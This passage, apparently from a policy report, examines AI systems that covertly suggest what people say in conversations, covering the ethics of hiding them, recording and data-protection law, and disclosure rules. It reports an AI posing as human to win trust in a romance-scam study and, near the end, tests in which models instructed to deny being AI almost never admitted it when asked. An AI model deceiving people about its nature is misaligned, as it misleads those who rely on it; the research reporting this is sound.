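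The article reports that all participants gave informed consent and that only the person receiving suggestions saw a tutorial. It does not state whether the unassisted partner knew that AI might be rewording the messages. The trial is therefore good evidence about live advice, but not necessarily about covert advice.

A partner's feeling of being understood could also be false, since GPT-3 wrote the sentence that produced it. But the people who received the suggestions also became more willing to respect their opponents, by about as much as their partners did. Some of the courtesy may have started as GPT-3's wording and become the recipients' own attitude.

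An operator can instruct an adviser to reinforce disagreement as easily as to improve a conversation. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o suggested messages during group discussions. One version took account of the other members' views. The other was instructed to reinforce the user's stance "even if it is divisive" and to avoid seeking compromise. Group members who see only the finished messages cannot tell which instructions produced them. An operator who defends hidden advice by saying it improves conversations should be ready to show the adviser's instructions.

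### When somebody means to exploit the counterpart

Romance scams show the damage a false impression of another person can do. The scammer spends weeks building an emotional bond by text before steering the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the bonding stage with 22 volunteers. For seven days, each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with a trained member of university staff and an AI system, believing that both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human's.

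In this experiment, the AI wrote to people itself rather than advising a human scammer. The result shows that a language model can win trust under a false identity, but not that a scammer would gain as much by taking its suggestions. The sample was also small, the difference amounts to about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps.

The interviews in the same paper are closer to covert advice. The researchers spoke to 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficked and forced to take part. All 34 of those interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. One routine use was to paste in a victim's messages and get a reply to send. In that case, the scammer is the person being advised and the criminal organisation is the operator.

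People may not be able to protect themselves from hidden advice by asking about it or by filtering messages. One volunteer suspected AI and asked the partner, who claimed to be typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. Gressel and colleagues also ran three commercial content filters on 250 invented romance-scam dialogues, and every warning was a false alarm. The individual messages were friendly and harmless. Checking messages for harmful content therefore can't replace asking what they lead the other person to believe.

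### Objections to hiding the advice

The main objection is that concealment deceives the counterpart about the advised person's skill, sincerity or effort.

One objection to hidden advice is that it misrepresents the skill of the person receiving it. A client might hire a consultant who answered every hard question fluently at their first meeting because a hidden adviser supplied the answers. If the consultant will always have the adviser, the client may get exactly the quality she expected, and her complaint is mostly about the price. If the work includes situations where the adviser is unavailable or wrong, she has paid for an ability the consultant doesn't have. The objection is therefore strongest when the other person needs the advised person to be able to cope alone.

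Sincerity is harder to separate from the words. "I understand why you're upset" is false if the speaker doesn't understand, whoever wrote it. People can sincerely adopt someone else's sentence, as when they choose a greetings card. But the recipient of a card can see that the verse is printed, whereas a listener who doesn't know that an AI supplied a sentence takes its wording as a sign of how carefully the speaker has listened.

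The effort a speaker puts into finding the words can be part of what the other person receives, and hidden advice can deceive them about that effort. An employee who gets an apology from her manager may care less about how well it is worded than about whether he thought through what he did. If he read it off a screen as it appeared, he may not have. The apology can still be accurate and lead to better treatment, so deception about effort often wrongs someone without harming them.

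Unequal bargaining power is a separate objection because it applies even if the counterpart forms no false belief about the person being advised. A company whose adviser has details of thousands of earlier negotiations can respond to each of a customer's hesitations as it happens, while the customer has only her own judgment. Concealing the adviser denies her the chance to respond to this imbalance, for example by asking for time, saying less or bringing help.

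This objection doesn't count against every user, since the adviser may be helping the weaker side. In the writing experiment, AI help made people whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident appear 18.3 points more confident, but added only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. A tenant who gets flustered in front of a landlord could gain a lot from such help. But the same result also means that the counterpart loses the most information about the people whose own words would have revealed the most.

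### Arguments for keeping it private

People have long rehearsed with friends, carried notes and paid speechwriters, usually without telling their listeners, which shows that hiding help is not wrong in itself. These examples work less well as a defence of live advice, because audiences expect speechwriters and teleprompters, and a prepared text can't react to the listener. Notes also contain only what the speaker thought worth preparing, whereas a live adviser may use a remark the listener made in confidence to choose the speaker's next line.

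If live advice becomes as familiar as speechwriting, people will no longer assume that every sentence is the speaker's own, and a speaker who doesn't mention an adviser will mislead them less. But they still won't know whether a particular speaker is using one at that moment. The students in the programming course knew that AI tools existed and still misjudged their partners.

Another defence is that hidden advice makes conversations better, with fewer insults and misunderstandings. The gun-policy trial supports the claim that live advice can do this, but it doesn't support hiding the advice. Argyle and colleagues compared assisted chats with unassisted ones and did not compare hidden advice with advice that both people knew about. An operator who relies on this defence needs evidence that the benefit would disappear if the other person knew about the advice.

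The case for privacy is strongest for people who need help to take part in a conversation at all. A man with memory loss might use glasses that quietly play his visitor's name. An autistic woman might want a signal that a colleague is trying to end the conversation, and someone with severe anxiety might need a first sentence to get started. Disclosing the adviser can reveal the person's condition, and it can also make others trust the speaker less. Without the adviser, some of these people would stay silent or stay at home, which wouldn't benefit the people they might have talked to either.

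Only some functions of a covert AI adviser are comparable to those of a hearing aid, which nobody has to declare. A hearing aid brings the other person's words to the user, and an adviser that signals when a colleague wants to leave does something similar. An adviser that composes the user's replies changes the evidence the other person receives. A disability gives someone a good reason to keep the first kind of help private, a weaker reason to hide the second, and no reason to misrepresent something the other person will act on.

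An operator's rules also affect privacy. If an employer allows advisers only as a medical exception, anyone seen using one has effectively revealed a diagnosis. For simple reminders, general permission is better than an exception, because using an adviser reveals nothing when everyone is allowed the same modest functions.

### A test for a particular encounter

These arguments raise two questions: what the counterpart relies on the person's own words to show, and whether the counterpart would act differently if they knew about the advice.

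| | Knowing would change what they do | Knowing would change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| They rely on the person's own words to show something | Do not hide the advice | At most a slight wrong, as with a neighbour's prompted words of condolence |
| They do not rely on the person's own words | Ask whether they would be entitled to react that way | Private use is acceptable |

Whether people expect a speaker's own words depends on the statement. A customer who doesn't mind where the facts about a product come from may still rely on "I'd buy this one myself" as the seller's honest opinion. An adviser could properly supply the facts in private, but not the personal recommendation.

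The question about entitlement keeps prejudiced reactions from counting in the test. An acquaintance might avoid a man after learning that he needs help with names, but that would be a reason to protect his privacy. The test should count the reaction of a borrower who would ask for a day to think after learning that the lender's agent had an adviser, because she is making a fair choice with her own money.

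The advised person is a poor judge of both questions, because hiding the adviser is convenient for them. An operator can get a better judgment by describing the exact help to people who have been customers or patients and asking what they would have done differently. Their answers will be imperfect, since writers in the British experiment said they disliked certain distortions and then approved paragraphs containing them. What people do in a trial should therefore count for more than what they say they would do.

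### A first date, a salary negotiation and a memory aid

On a first date, each person is trying to find out what the other is like. Almost everything the other person says is evidence, and so is how they handle a silence. An adviser that writes one person's replies makes that evidence misleading, and most people who discovered this would reconsider a second date. Both points count against hiding such an adviser.

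More limited help can pass the test. Suppose a nervous man's watch vibrates when he has talked for two minutes without pausing. He still has to notice that his date looks bored and think of a question to ask her, so she hears his own curiosity or lack of it. He could reasonably keep the device to himself for an evening. The case for telling her gets stronger if they keep seeing each other, because she will start to base larger decisions on how well he seems to listen. If she asks whether he is getting help and he says no, he is lying, whatever the device does.

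In a salary negotiation, whether hidden advice is acceptable depends on who has the adviser. An AI might tell an employee through an earpiece to ask for 8% more and then wait. Her employer relies on her words to learn what she wants and whether she has another offer, but not normally to learn whether she thought of the tactic herself. He already expects her to have prepared, and though he might bargain harder if he knew about the adviser, her tactics are her own business, much as his budget is his. She may therefore keep the adviser private, but she may not repeat an invented rival offer, because that would deceive him with or without an earpiece. If her job is negotiating, the employer may also be using the conversation to test her ability, and hidden help would defeat that purpose.

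Now suppose the manager has the adviser, and it uses the employee's hesitations to estimate the lowest salary she would accept. At its suggestion, he tells her, "This is the most we can do." She takes this to be the company's real limit. If she had known that the adviser suggested it, she could have asked to continue by email or brought a union representative. An employer should not hide such an adviser, because doing so misleads the employee, costs her money, and adds to the advantage the employer already has from knowing what everyone else in the company earns.

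The memory aid is the easiest of the three to defend. A woman with early dementia meets a former neighbour and hears a whispered prompt from her glasses with his name and news of his new grandson. He may think she remembered because she is fond of him. She probably is, since she chose to use the help to greet him properly, though he slightly overestimates her memory. He would hardly treat her differently if he knew about the prompt, and if he did turn colder, she is entitled to avoid that. Recording his voice and storing facts about his family raise a separate question of consent.

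The same hidden advice can be objectionable when a different person receives it. A seller who is prompted to ask a customer "How is your new grandson?" wants her to believe that he took a personal interest and remembered. This may make her less cautious and lead her to buy more, but it probably wouldn't if she knew that the question came from a database.

The woman with dementia also cannot keep the aid private in every situation. A solicitor may ask her to explain a new will in her own words to check that she understands it. If the glasses supply the explanation, he could approve a will that she doesn't understand. She should tell him about the glasses or take them off.

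## Getting consent from the people the system listens to

The woman with early dementia may keep her memory aid private from her former neighbour, but the glasses had to capture his voice to work, and nobody asked for his consent. Consent to that capture is separate from disclosure of the advice. A customer who knows all about the adviser may still object to its developer keeping recordings of her voice.

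Some laws apply as soon as software analyses what a person says, even if the operator keeps no recording. An AI adviser must analyse a question before it can suggest an answer. Deleting the words seconds later limits what a leak could expose, but the software has already analysed them by then.

### Who has to agree to a recording

In the United States, whose consent is needed to record a conversation depends partly on where each person in it is. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) allows a private person to record a conversation if one party consents, and that party can be the person recording. This rule doesn't protect someone who records in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Most states have a similar one-party rule, but about a dozen require everyone's consent for at least some conversations.

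California is one of them, and three sections of its Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) matter most here:

- Section 631 prohibits reading or learning the contents of a message in transit without the consent of all parties. It does not require a recording, and it also covers anyone who helps.
- Section 632 prohibits recording a confidential conversation, or eavesdropping on it with a device, without everyone's consent.
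- Section 632.7 prohibits recording calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone without everyone's consent, whether or not the call is confidential.

People can claim $5,000 per violation without proving a financial loss, so 10,000 calls could expose a company to $50 million.

The words "in transit" are a particular problem for live advice, because the system has to analyse what people say while the conversation is still going on. The developer of a tool that analyses stored calls overnight can at least argue that each message had already arrived.

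### When the developer counts as a third party

Section 631 does not stop people from listening to their own conversations. The dispute is whether the developer is supplying a tool, like a tape recorder, or is itself listening in. Under the "extension test", a developer is a third party only if it uses the speech for its own purposes. Under the stricter "capability test", a developer is a third party if it could use the speech that way, even if it doesn't.

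*Ambriz v. Google* is the most relevant case because it concerns Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, which gives contact center staff live transcripts and suggested replies. In June 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the first complaint but allowed Misael Ambriz, a Verizon customer, to amend it (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*). The judge treated Google as Verizon's agent and applied an exemption for telephone companies, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024).

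In February 2025, the judge applied the capability test and allowed the amended complaint to proceed, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). Google's terms let it use call data for its own purposes if the business client agreed, which made it plausible that Google was capable of doing so. The judge also found that transcribing calls and suggesting guidance in real time could count as learning their contents in transit. Google argued that its software was not a "person", but the judge held that Google is legally a person and had acted through the software. Developers therefore can't count on the defence that no human was listening.

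A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so no court has yet found that Google broke the law. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint again. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) reports that Google filed its final brief in support of dismissing the third amended complaint on 10 September 2026. The motion then awaited a ruling.

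Other California judges have adopted the capability test. One did so in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a case about software that takes restaurant orders by phone (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). A judge in San Diego's federal district did so in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about call analysis (Farley and Saladrigas, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, 2026).

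Companies have won on narrower grounds. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, an Illinois judge dismissed a federal claim because RingCentral, which carried the clinics' calls, analysed them in the ordinary course of its business as an AI-powered phone service. This exception applies to communications providers, so the developer of a separate overlay may not be able to use it. In *Guerra v. Papa John's*, a California judge ruled for the pizza chain and its call-centre contractor before trial. The ruling depended on whether their end of the call used landline or mobile equipment, not on what callers had agreed to. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for defendants, advises companies to check which kind they use.

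Some plaintiffs have failed because they could not show a concrete injury, which federal courts require. In 2025 the federal appeals court that covers California held in *Popa v. Microsoft* that routine website tracking caused no such injury. Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory* presents this as the opposite of the approach in *Ambriz*. "Collapse" seems too strong, since the *Popa* court was deciding who may sue, and the *Valencia* judge adopted the capability test about three months later. But *Popa* makes large cases harder. In July 2026 a judge relied on it to refuse a class action over alleged privacy violations because the court would have to examine each member's injury separately, according to Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026).

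Secret listening to a voice call is easier to recognise as an injury than website tracking. The *Lisota* judge compared secret listening to intrusion on seclusion, a long-established wrong, and found that the plaintiff met the federal injury requirement, but dismissed her claim on other grounds. Plaintiffs can also sue in California's own courts, which don't apply that requirement.

The newest cases involve products that are more like privately bought advisers. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes a suit by a woman who never used the notetaking app Granola but says that another participant's copy captured her video meetings. Her complaint quotes Granola's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." A developer that advertises its product this way will find it hard to argue later that everyone in the meeting consented.

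| Case | What the software allegedly does | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Transcribes calls and suggests replies to agents | Google's motion to dismiss awaits a ruling (September 2026) |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Answers restaurant calls and takes orders | Claims may proceed (August 2025) |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Analyses calls for the company that receives them | Claims may proceed (November 2025) |
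| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | Transcribes and analyses calls to dental clinics | Judge dismissed the federal claim but left room to refile (January 2026) |
| *Guerra v. Papa John's* | Records customer calls | Companies won before trial (mid-2026) |
| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | Takes notes in meetings, unseen by other participants | New case (July 2026) |
| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | Answers and transcribes restaurant calls | New case (July 2026) |

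An operator can reduce the third-party risk by choosing an adviser whose developer never receives the speech. If the speech must leave the operator's equipment, the contract should bar the developer from using it for anything other than providing the advice. The contract alone may not satisfy a judge who applies the capability test, so technical limits on the developer's access are also worth having.

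### Data protection in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more than recording. Article 4 defines processing to include collecting, using and transmitting personal data, so an operator that transcribes a customer's question has processed it, even if the operator discards the text a second later. The UK has kept largely the same rules in the UK GDPR.

Purely personal or household activity is exempt. The exemption may cover the woman who uses her memory aid at a friend's house, but in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice refused it to a man whose home camera also filmed the street. The exemption doesn't cover a seller at work. A developer that processes speech on its own servers has to comply even when the user is exempt.

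An operator needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, and consent is one of six. Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. An operator can instead rely on its legitimate interests if it needs the processing for a real purpose and the other person's interests don't outweigh that need. Some European companies could therefore use an adviser lawfully without asking for consent. But if a searchable manual would help an agent nearly as much, the company will struggle to show that it needs to analyse every caller's speech. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of approved interests, such as preventing crime, but helping a seller isn't among them.

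Article 13 requires notice when the operator collects the data. The notice must cover who is responsible, the purpose and lawful basis, who receives the data, how long the data will be kept, and the person's rights. On a call, the operator can say the essentials aloud and send a link to the rest.

Article 9 of the GDPR adds protection for sensitive data, including data about health, religion and political opinions, and biometric data used to identify someone. The operator needs explicit consent or another specific exception to process it. If a customer says she needs a refund because she is starting chemotherapy, the adviser has her health data, even if the operator didn't want it. Matching a voice to a stored voiceprint identifies the speaker and so falls under Article 9, but separating two voices in a transcript may not.

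The operator may store data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. Live advice ends with the conversation, so the operator needs a separate justification for keeping anything afterwards, such as needing a limited log for a later audit. If the developer trains its own models on the speech, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own lawful basis.

National recording laws still apply when a system complies with the GDPR. Section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code, for example, makes it an offence to record someone's private speech without authority.

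### What researchers have built so far

These duties are only useful if products can carry them out. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that serve one user but end up involving other people. They found five pathways by which this happens:

- Several people share an assistant, as when a family uses one account.
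- A user's assistant writes to other people, negotiates with them or acts on the user's behalf.
- Separate users' data mix in shared infrastructure, such as a common memory store.
- The user's emails, messages or files contain information about someone else.
- The assistant's microphone or camera picks up people nearby.

A live adviser involves counterparts and bystanders mainly through its microphone, and sometimes through a memory profile. Researchers have paid these people less attention. Of the 123 instances of involvement recorded in the review, only 23 concerned people who appeared in a user's data or came within range of a device. The other 100 concerned people who used an assistant or dealt with one directly.

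The reviewers identified 118 risks in five domains. Of these, 52 involved information crossing from one person's context into another's, 21 confusion over who had authority, 20 mistakes about who was speaking or when to respond, 17 poor coordination in groups, and 8 social disruption. These counts reflect what researchers studied and don't measure how often harm occurs. Of the 58 studies, 30 were preprints.

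Researchers had built or tested protections for 32 of the risks and had only proposed them for another 70. The remaining 16 had neither. The working protections included separate profiles for different speakers, divisions between private and shared memory, permission checks, and a way for assistants to request missing information from each other.

The protections researchers built mostly limit what a device collects, by capturing only the owner's voice, filtering out incidental speakers or cropping images before upload. In the image system, the user, not the person pictured, confirms the upload. Researchers only proposed live consent requests, visible recording signals, opt-outs for bystanders and notices about storage, although some camera glasses already have recording lights. The review found little evidence that anyone has tested a practical way for an overheard person to refuse, though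 it did not systematically cover industry reports.

A filter might also keep the speech of someone who refused consent if it misidentifies the speaker. Several studies found that assistants confused speakers with similar voices.

### What makes consent real

Consent means little if a person can't refuse. A woman calling her electricity company because her power is out has no real choice if she can only avoid the AI adviser by hanging up. The agent should be able to switch it off for that call without sending her to the back of the queue. The company also has to make sure agents can do the job without it.

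People also need to know what they are agreeing to. In *Ambriz*, Google says its business clients told callers that outside companies would record and "assist with" their calls, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' reply that Google can't base its own consent on those companies' policies. Even if Google wins, a caller who hears that another company will "assist" may not guess that software will analyse each sentence. Farley and Saladrigas warn businesses that the notice "this call may be recorded" may not cover live analysis by a third party.

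Even when a request for consent is clear, workers may not feel free to refuse. A system that advises a call-centre agent also processes the agent's own voice, and an agent who depends on the job may agree for that reason alone. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers consent an unlikely legal basis for processing workers' data because workers can rarely refuse freely. An employer should therefore find another lawful basis, consult staff, and prohibit managers from using the transcripts for discipline.

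A pupil is in much the same position with a teacher. A parent's signature may satisfy a legal requirement, but it doesn't help a pupil who would rather not speak in front of the microphone. The school should let the pupil take part without the adviser and without giving a reason. Even if everyone agrees to their use, the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer the emotions of workers or pupils from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

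The operator often can't ask bystanders for consent. A person at the next desk may not know that the microphone is on, and a child who walks into a video call can't weigh a privacy notice. The operator should not treat their silence as consent. It should keep advisers out of places such as waiting rooms, discard incidental speech at once, and never base hints on it.

### Asking people and capturing less

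| Measure | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken request | Lets the counterpart answer before capture begins | Misses late arrivals and bystanders |
| Standing notice | Informs people who read it in time | Does not show that anyone read it or agreed |
| Visible light | Alerts people nearby that a sensor is on | Does not explain the purpose, and callers can't see it |
| On-device processing | Keeps speech away from the developer | Still captures people who have not agreed |
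| Capture limited to the wearer's voice | Excludes other people's voices if it works | Misses the counterpart's questions and can confuse similar voices |

Asking people aloud is the only method that gets an answer from them. Notices and lights can support the request, but they don't show that a person agreed. Processing speech on the device is the best protection against the developer using it later, and may avoid the third-party problem under section 631, but the advised person could still break section 632 by recording a confidential conversation.

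Capturing only the wearer's voice is better for privacy but removes much of what the system needs to give advice. The wearer could repeat a customer's question, for example by asking, "You'd like to know whether the warranty covers water damage?" This keeps the customer's voice out of the system, but not the information in her question. A more useful compromise is to capture only the wearer and the people who have agreed. This is easier on video calls where the platform supplies each participant's audio separately, because the software doesn't have to recognise voices.

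### A video call across three places

Suppose a seller in New York wants to use an AI adviser that sends speech to its developer's servers. She will be on a call with a customer in San Francisco and an engineer from her own company's Munich office. New York requires only one party's consent, so hers might be enough if everyone were there, but it isn't enough for this call. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied the state's all-party consent law to calls with Californian clients that a broker's staff had recorded in Georgia, where one party's consent is enough. The engineer's speech also falls under the GDPR and German criminal law. The company should therefore ask everyone on the call for consent.

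1. Two days before the call, the company sends both of them a short notice. It names the developer, explains that software would transcribe their speech to help the seller answer questions, and gives the storage period. It also promises that the call will go ahead if anyone refuses.
2. The seller starts the call with the adviser off and asks each person separately. The customer agrees, but the engineer would rather not take part.
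3. The engineer doesn't have to give a reason. His company should have a lawful basis that doesn't depend on his consent, but it promised him a choice and should respect it. The seller excludes his audio if the software can do that reliably. Otherwise, she leaves the adviser off for everyone.
4. The customer's manager joins twenty minutes later. The seller pauses the adviser and asks him too.
5. When the customer wants to discuss her budget privately, the seller switches the adviser off again. She doesn't ask the customer to fill in a form.

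### Signs that consent has failed

Consent is most clearly missing when the AI adviser was running before anyone asked for it. The complaint against SoundHound alleges that callers reached its servers before a person greeted them. Asking for consent later in such a call can't cover speech the system has already analysed.

An operator should also distrust a consent record written by the listening software. Farley and Saladrigas describe two California lawsuits, *Saucedo v. Sharp Healthcare* and *Stewart v. Kurien*, in which patients allege that AI-generated medical notes falsely stated that they had agreed to be recorded. These are only allegations, but an operator can avoid the problem by having a person record each answer, with the time, before switching the adviser on.

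If nobody refuses in thousands of calls, people may not be hearing the question or may think they have no choice. Longer waits for people who refuse also suggest that consent isn't freely given. The operator can call a small sample of customers afterwards and ask what they thought would happen to their words. If most of them describe an ordinary recording, the operator has not explained the live analysis clearly enough.

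Consent has also failed if speech collected for live advice is used in staff appraisals or added to the developer's training data without a separate agreement. The operator should then stop the capture, find out whose speech it holds, and tell those people what happened, because a revised notice helps only people who speak after the change. It should also delete whatever it has no other lawful reason to keep.

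## Choosing what to disclose, to whom and when

Disclosure means telling the counterpart about the live advice itself, so consent to transcription doesn't replace it. European and American law require disclosure less often than one might expect, which leaves much of the choice to operators and the people being advised.

### Article 50 and the human in between

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires developers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to design them so that those people learn they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious (European Commission, *Article 50*).

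A live adviser clearly interacts with the seller, who already knows about it. The text alone doesn't settle whether it also interacts directly with the customer, since the system takes in her words and the seller speaks its words to her. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say it does not. They exclude exchanges in which a human stands between the system and the other person, such as when customer service staff use AI tools to help them communicate. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, likewise excludes AI that communicates "through a human intermediary".

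The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. A customer could start a challenge by citing the guidelines' warning that developers should not use the mere possibility of human review to escape the duty. Where a service mixes AI and human replies, the guidelines exempt the AI's replies only if people have "properly reviewed" and sent them. In the LlamaPIE conversations, wearers resumed speaking within about a second and a half of a hint, which is too little time for a proper review. A court would probably still side with an operator whose agents choose their own words, but it might not if the agents must read out every line.

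The guidelines also say that Article 50 is meant to help people recognise "AI-mediated interactions". A call with a covertly advised seller seems to be one, so the Act's aim covers the customer better than its wording does.

Another paragraph of Article 50 does protect the customer if the adviser analyses her voice for emotion. Operators must inform everyone exposed to an emotion recognition system, which the Act defines as AI that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. If an adviser judges from a customer's tone that she is about to give in, the operator has to tell her that such a system is running, though not why, even if only the seller sees the result. An adviser that looks for the same signs in a transcript probably falls outside this rule, because words alone aren't biometric data. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

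Consumer law may require more disclosure than Article 50 does. The European Commission points out that EU rules separately prohibit misleading omissions about the main characteristics of a service. A coach who advertises her "undivided personal attention" and then reads most of her questions from an AI tool on her tablet could break those rules without breaking Article 50.

### When the adviser helps decide about someone

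Article 26(11) of the AI Act applies whether or not the AI system interacts with anyone directly. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III that "make decisions or assist in making decisions related to natural persons". The operator must tell those people that it is using the system on them. Annex III includes many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and assessing students.

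Suppose an AI adviser rates a loan applicant's creditworthiness during a call and prompts the bank's clerk to ask for a guarantor. The bank would have to tell the applicant that it is using the system, even though she speaks only to the clerk. Under Recital 93, an explanatory passage of the EU AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the notice should also state the system's purpose, the type of decision and the person's right to an explanation. These duties normally wouldn't apply to an adviser that helps an agent explain a phone tariff, because that use isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

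Article 26(11) requires a recruiter whose AI adviser rates a candidate's interview answers to tell the candidate. It doesn't require a candidate to disclose her own hidden adviser, because that adviser doesn't help anyone make a decision about the recruiter.

The duty has not started yet. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A bank that adopts an adviser now should still plan for the notice, since adding a disclosure to a running service is harder than starting with one.

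Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must also inform the affected workers and their representatives. A call centre would have to notify its agents if the AI system advising them also scored their performance. Under Article 2(11), EU countries and collective agreements may give workers stronger protection (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026).

The AI Act exempts people from the operator's duties when they use an adviser in a purely personal, non-professional way. It therefore does not require a man who uses one on a first date to tell his date, though he may have a moral duty to do so. A freelance consultant who uses one for work counts as a professional user, even if she pays for the subscription herself.

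### Utah, California and Illinois

US state laws differ mainly in what triggers the duty to disclose. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as amended in 2025, a business must tell customers they are dealing with generative AI if they clearly ask. Members of regulated professions must disclose this without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical, legal or financial advice. Both duties concern people who are interacting with generative AI, so an accountant who takes AI suggestions from a screen probably doesn't have to tell her client, because the client is interacting with her.

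California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken communications about a patient's clinical information. They must add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the communication. The disclaimer might therefore be required when a receptionist reads out an AI adviser's sentence about test results, but not when a nurse does. The statute doesn't specify whether a glance in mid-conversation counts as review.

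California also has the BOT Act, which prohibits using automated accounts to deceive people online in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The Act doesn't cover a human seller, because she isn't a bot even if software writes most of what she says.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025, which applies to therapy, is the strictest of these laws. Before a therapist uses AI for support in a session that she records or transcribes, she must tell the client in writing that she will use it and for what specific purpose, and the client must consent. She may not let AI detect a client's emotions or mental state. The Act also excludes therapeutic communication from the support it allows, so an AI adviser that suggests what the therapist should say next may be unlawful even if the client consents.

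### Five rules to choose from

Where no law covers disclosure, an operator has to decide on a rule, and so does anyone who brings their own AI adviser to a conversation.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone beforehand | People can refuse, or adjust what they say | People forget, and latecomers miss it |
| Post a general notice | It is cheap and singles nobody out | Readers may think it refers to transcription or a chatbot |
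| Answer truthfully when asked | It protects the user's privacy and rarely interrupts | It helps only people who already suspect something |
| Disclose only material help | It avoids notices about trivial prompts | The advised person may be the judge of what is material |
| Agree on rules for the setting | Everyone knows what to expect and can use the same help | Strangers rarely have time to negotiate |

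In every setting, people who are asked whether an AI is advising them should at minimum answer truthfully, because no legitimate use of an adviser depends on lying about it. An employee can't follow this rule if she faces discipline for admitting that she uses an adviser, so her employer has to let her answer and give her wording to use.

The operator should tell the counterpart beforehand about any material help. Help is material if the counterpart would reasonably act differently if they knew about it. The operator should decide which functions are material before any conversation starts, because the advised person has little time to judge and an interest in saying nothing. Retrieving an order number is not material in most calls, but suggesting a reply to a customer's objection usually is, and so is supplying any sentence that is presented as the agent's own opinion. If a call moves from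 deliveries to a loan, the operator has to disclose the help before the AI makes its first suggestion about the loan.

General notices need specific wording. For systems covered by Article 50(1), the European Commission rejects "Services on this website use AI" as too vague, along with notices that appear only in the terms and conditions or merely name the technology. Those are good standards for live advice too. For example, "Software suggests replies to our staff while they talk to you" gives customers the fact they need.

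The European Commission considers one prominent notice at the start enough for most chatbots but expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, insurance, health advice and complaints. Long conversations probably need reminders too, since even the 404 Media reporter forgot that Cluely's co-founder was using his product.

A late disclosure is better than none if the person can still act on it. A seller who forgot to mention the AI adviser can write to the customer before she signs, or before her right to cancel expires. People other than the customer may also need to know. For example, a manager who praises an agent's empathy after reading a transcript may not realize that the software could have suggested the words, and could promote the wrong person.

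### Why "Are you an AI?" is the wrong question

The rule about truthful answers has a counterpart in chatbot design. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, propose that an AI system should always identify itself when someone directly asks. The system could still play a role and answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?", but if someone asks whether it is human, it would have to say plainly that it is an AI. Developers would build this into the model through training or an attached filter, so that a company using the model couldn't remove it as easily as a label on a web page.

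The team also tested six existing models against this standard, using 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 text exchanges per model. When the instructions described an ordinary helpful assistant, most models identified themselves as AI nearly every time. A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, cut the rate to under 50% for most models. When the instructions told the models not to admit being AI, the rate fell below 1.5% for all six. Adding a rule to always disclose raised it only to somewhere under 25%.

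The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both old by late 2026, and each test was a single question in English, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. But the results do show that a developer can't assume a model will keep behaving honestly regardless of the instructions an operator adds.

Even a model that passed this test perfectly would not help a customer whose seller is being advised by an AI. If she asks "Am I talking to an AI?", the seller can truthfully say no. The AI's microphone may pick up the question, but its answer appears only on the seller's screen. The customer would have to ask "Is anything suggesting what you say to me?" and then trust the seller's reply. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help people who never think to ask. The echoborg experiments suggest that few people would think to ask when they can hear or see a human speaking.

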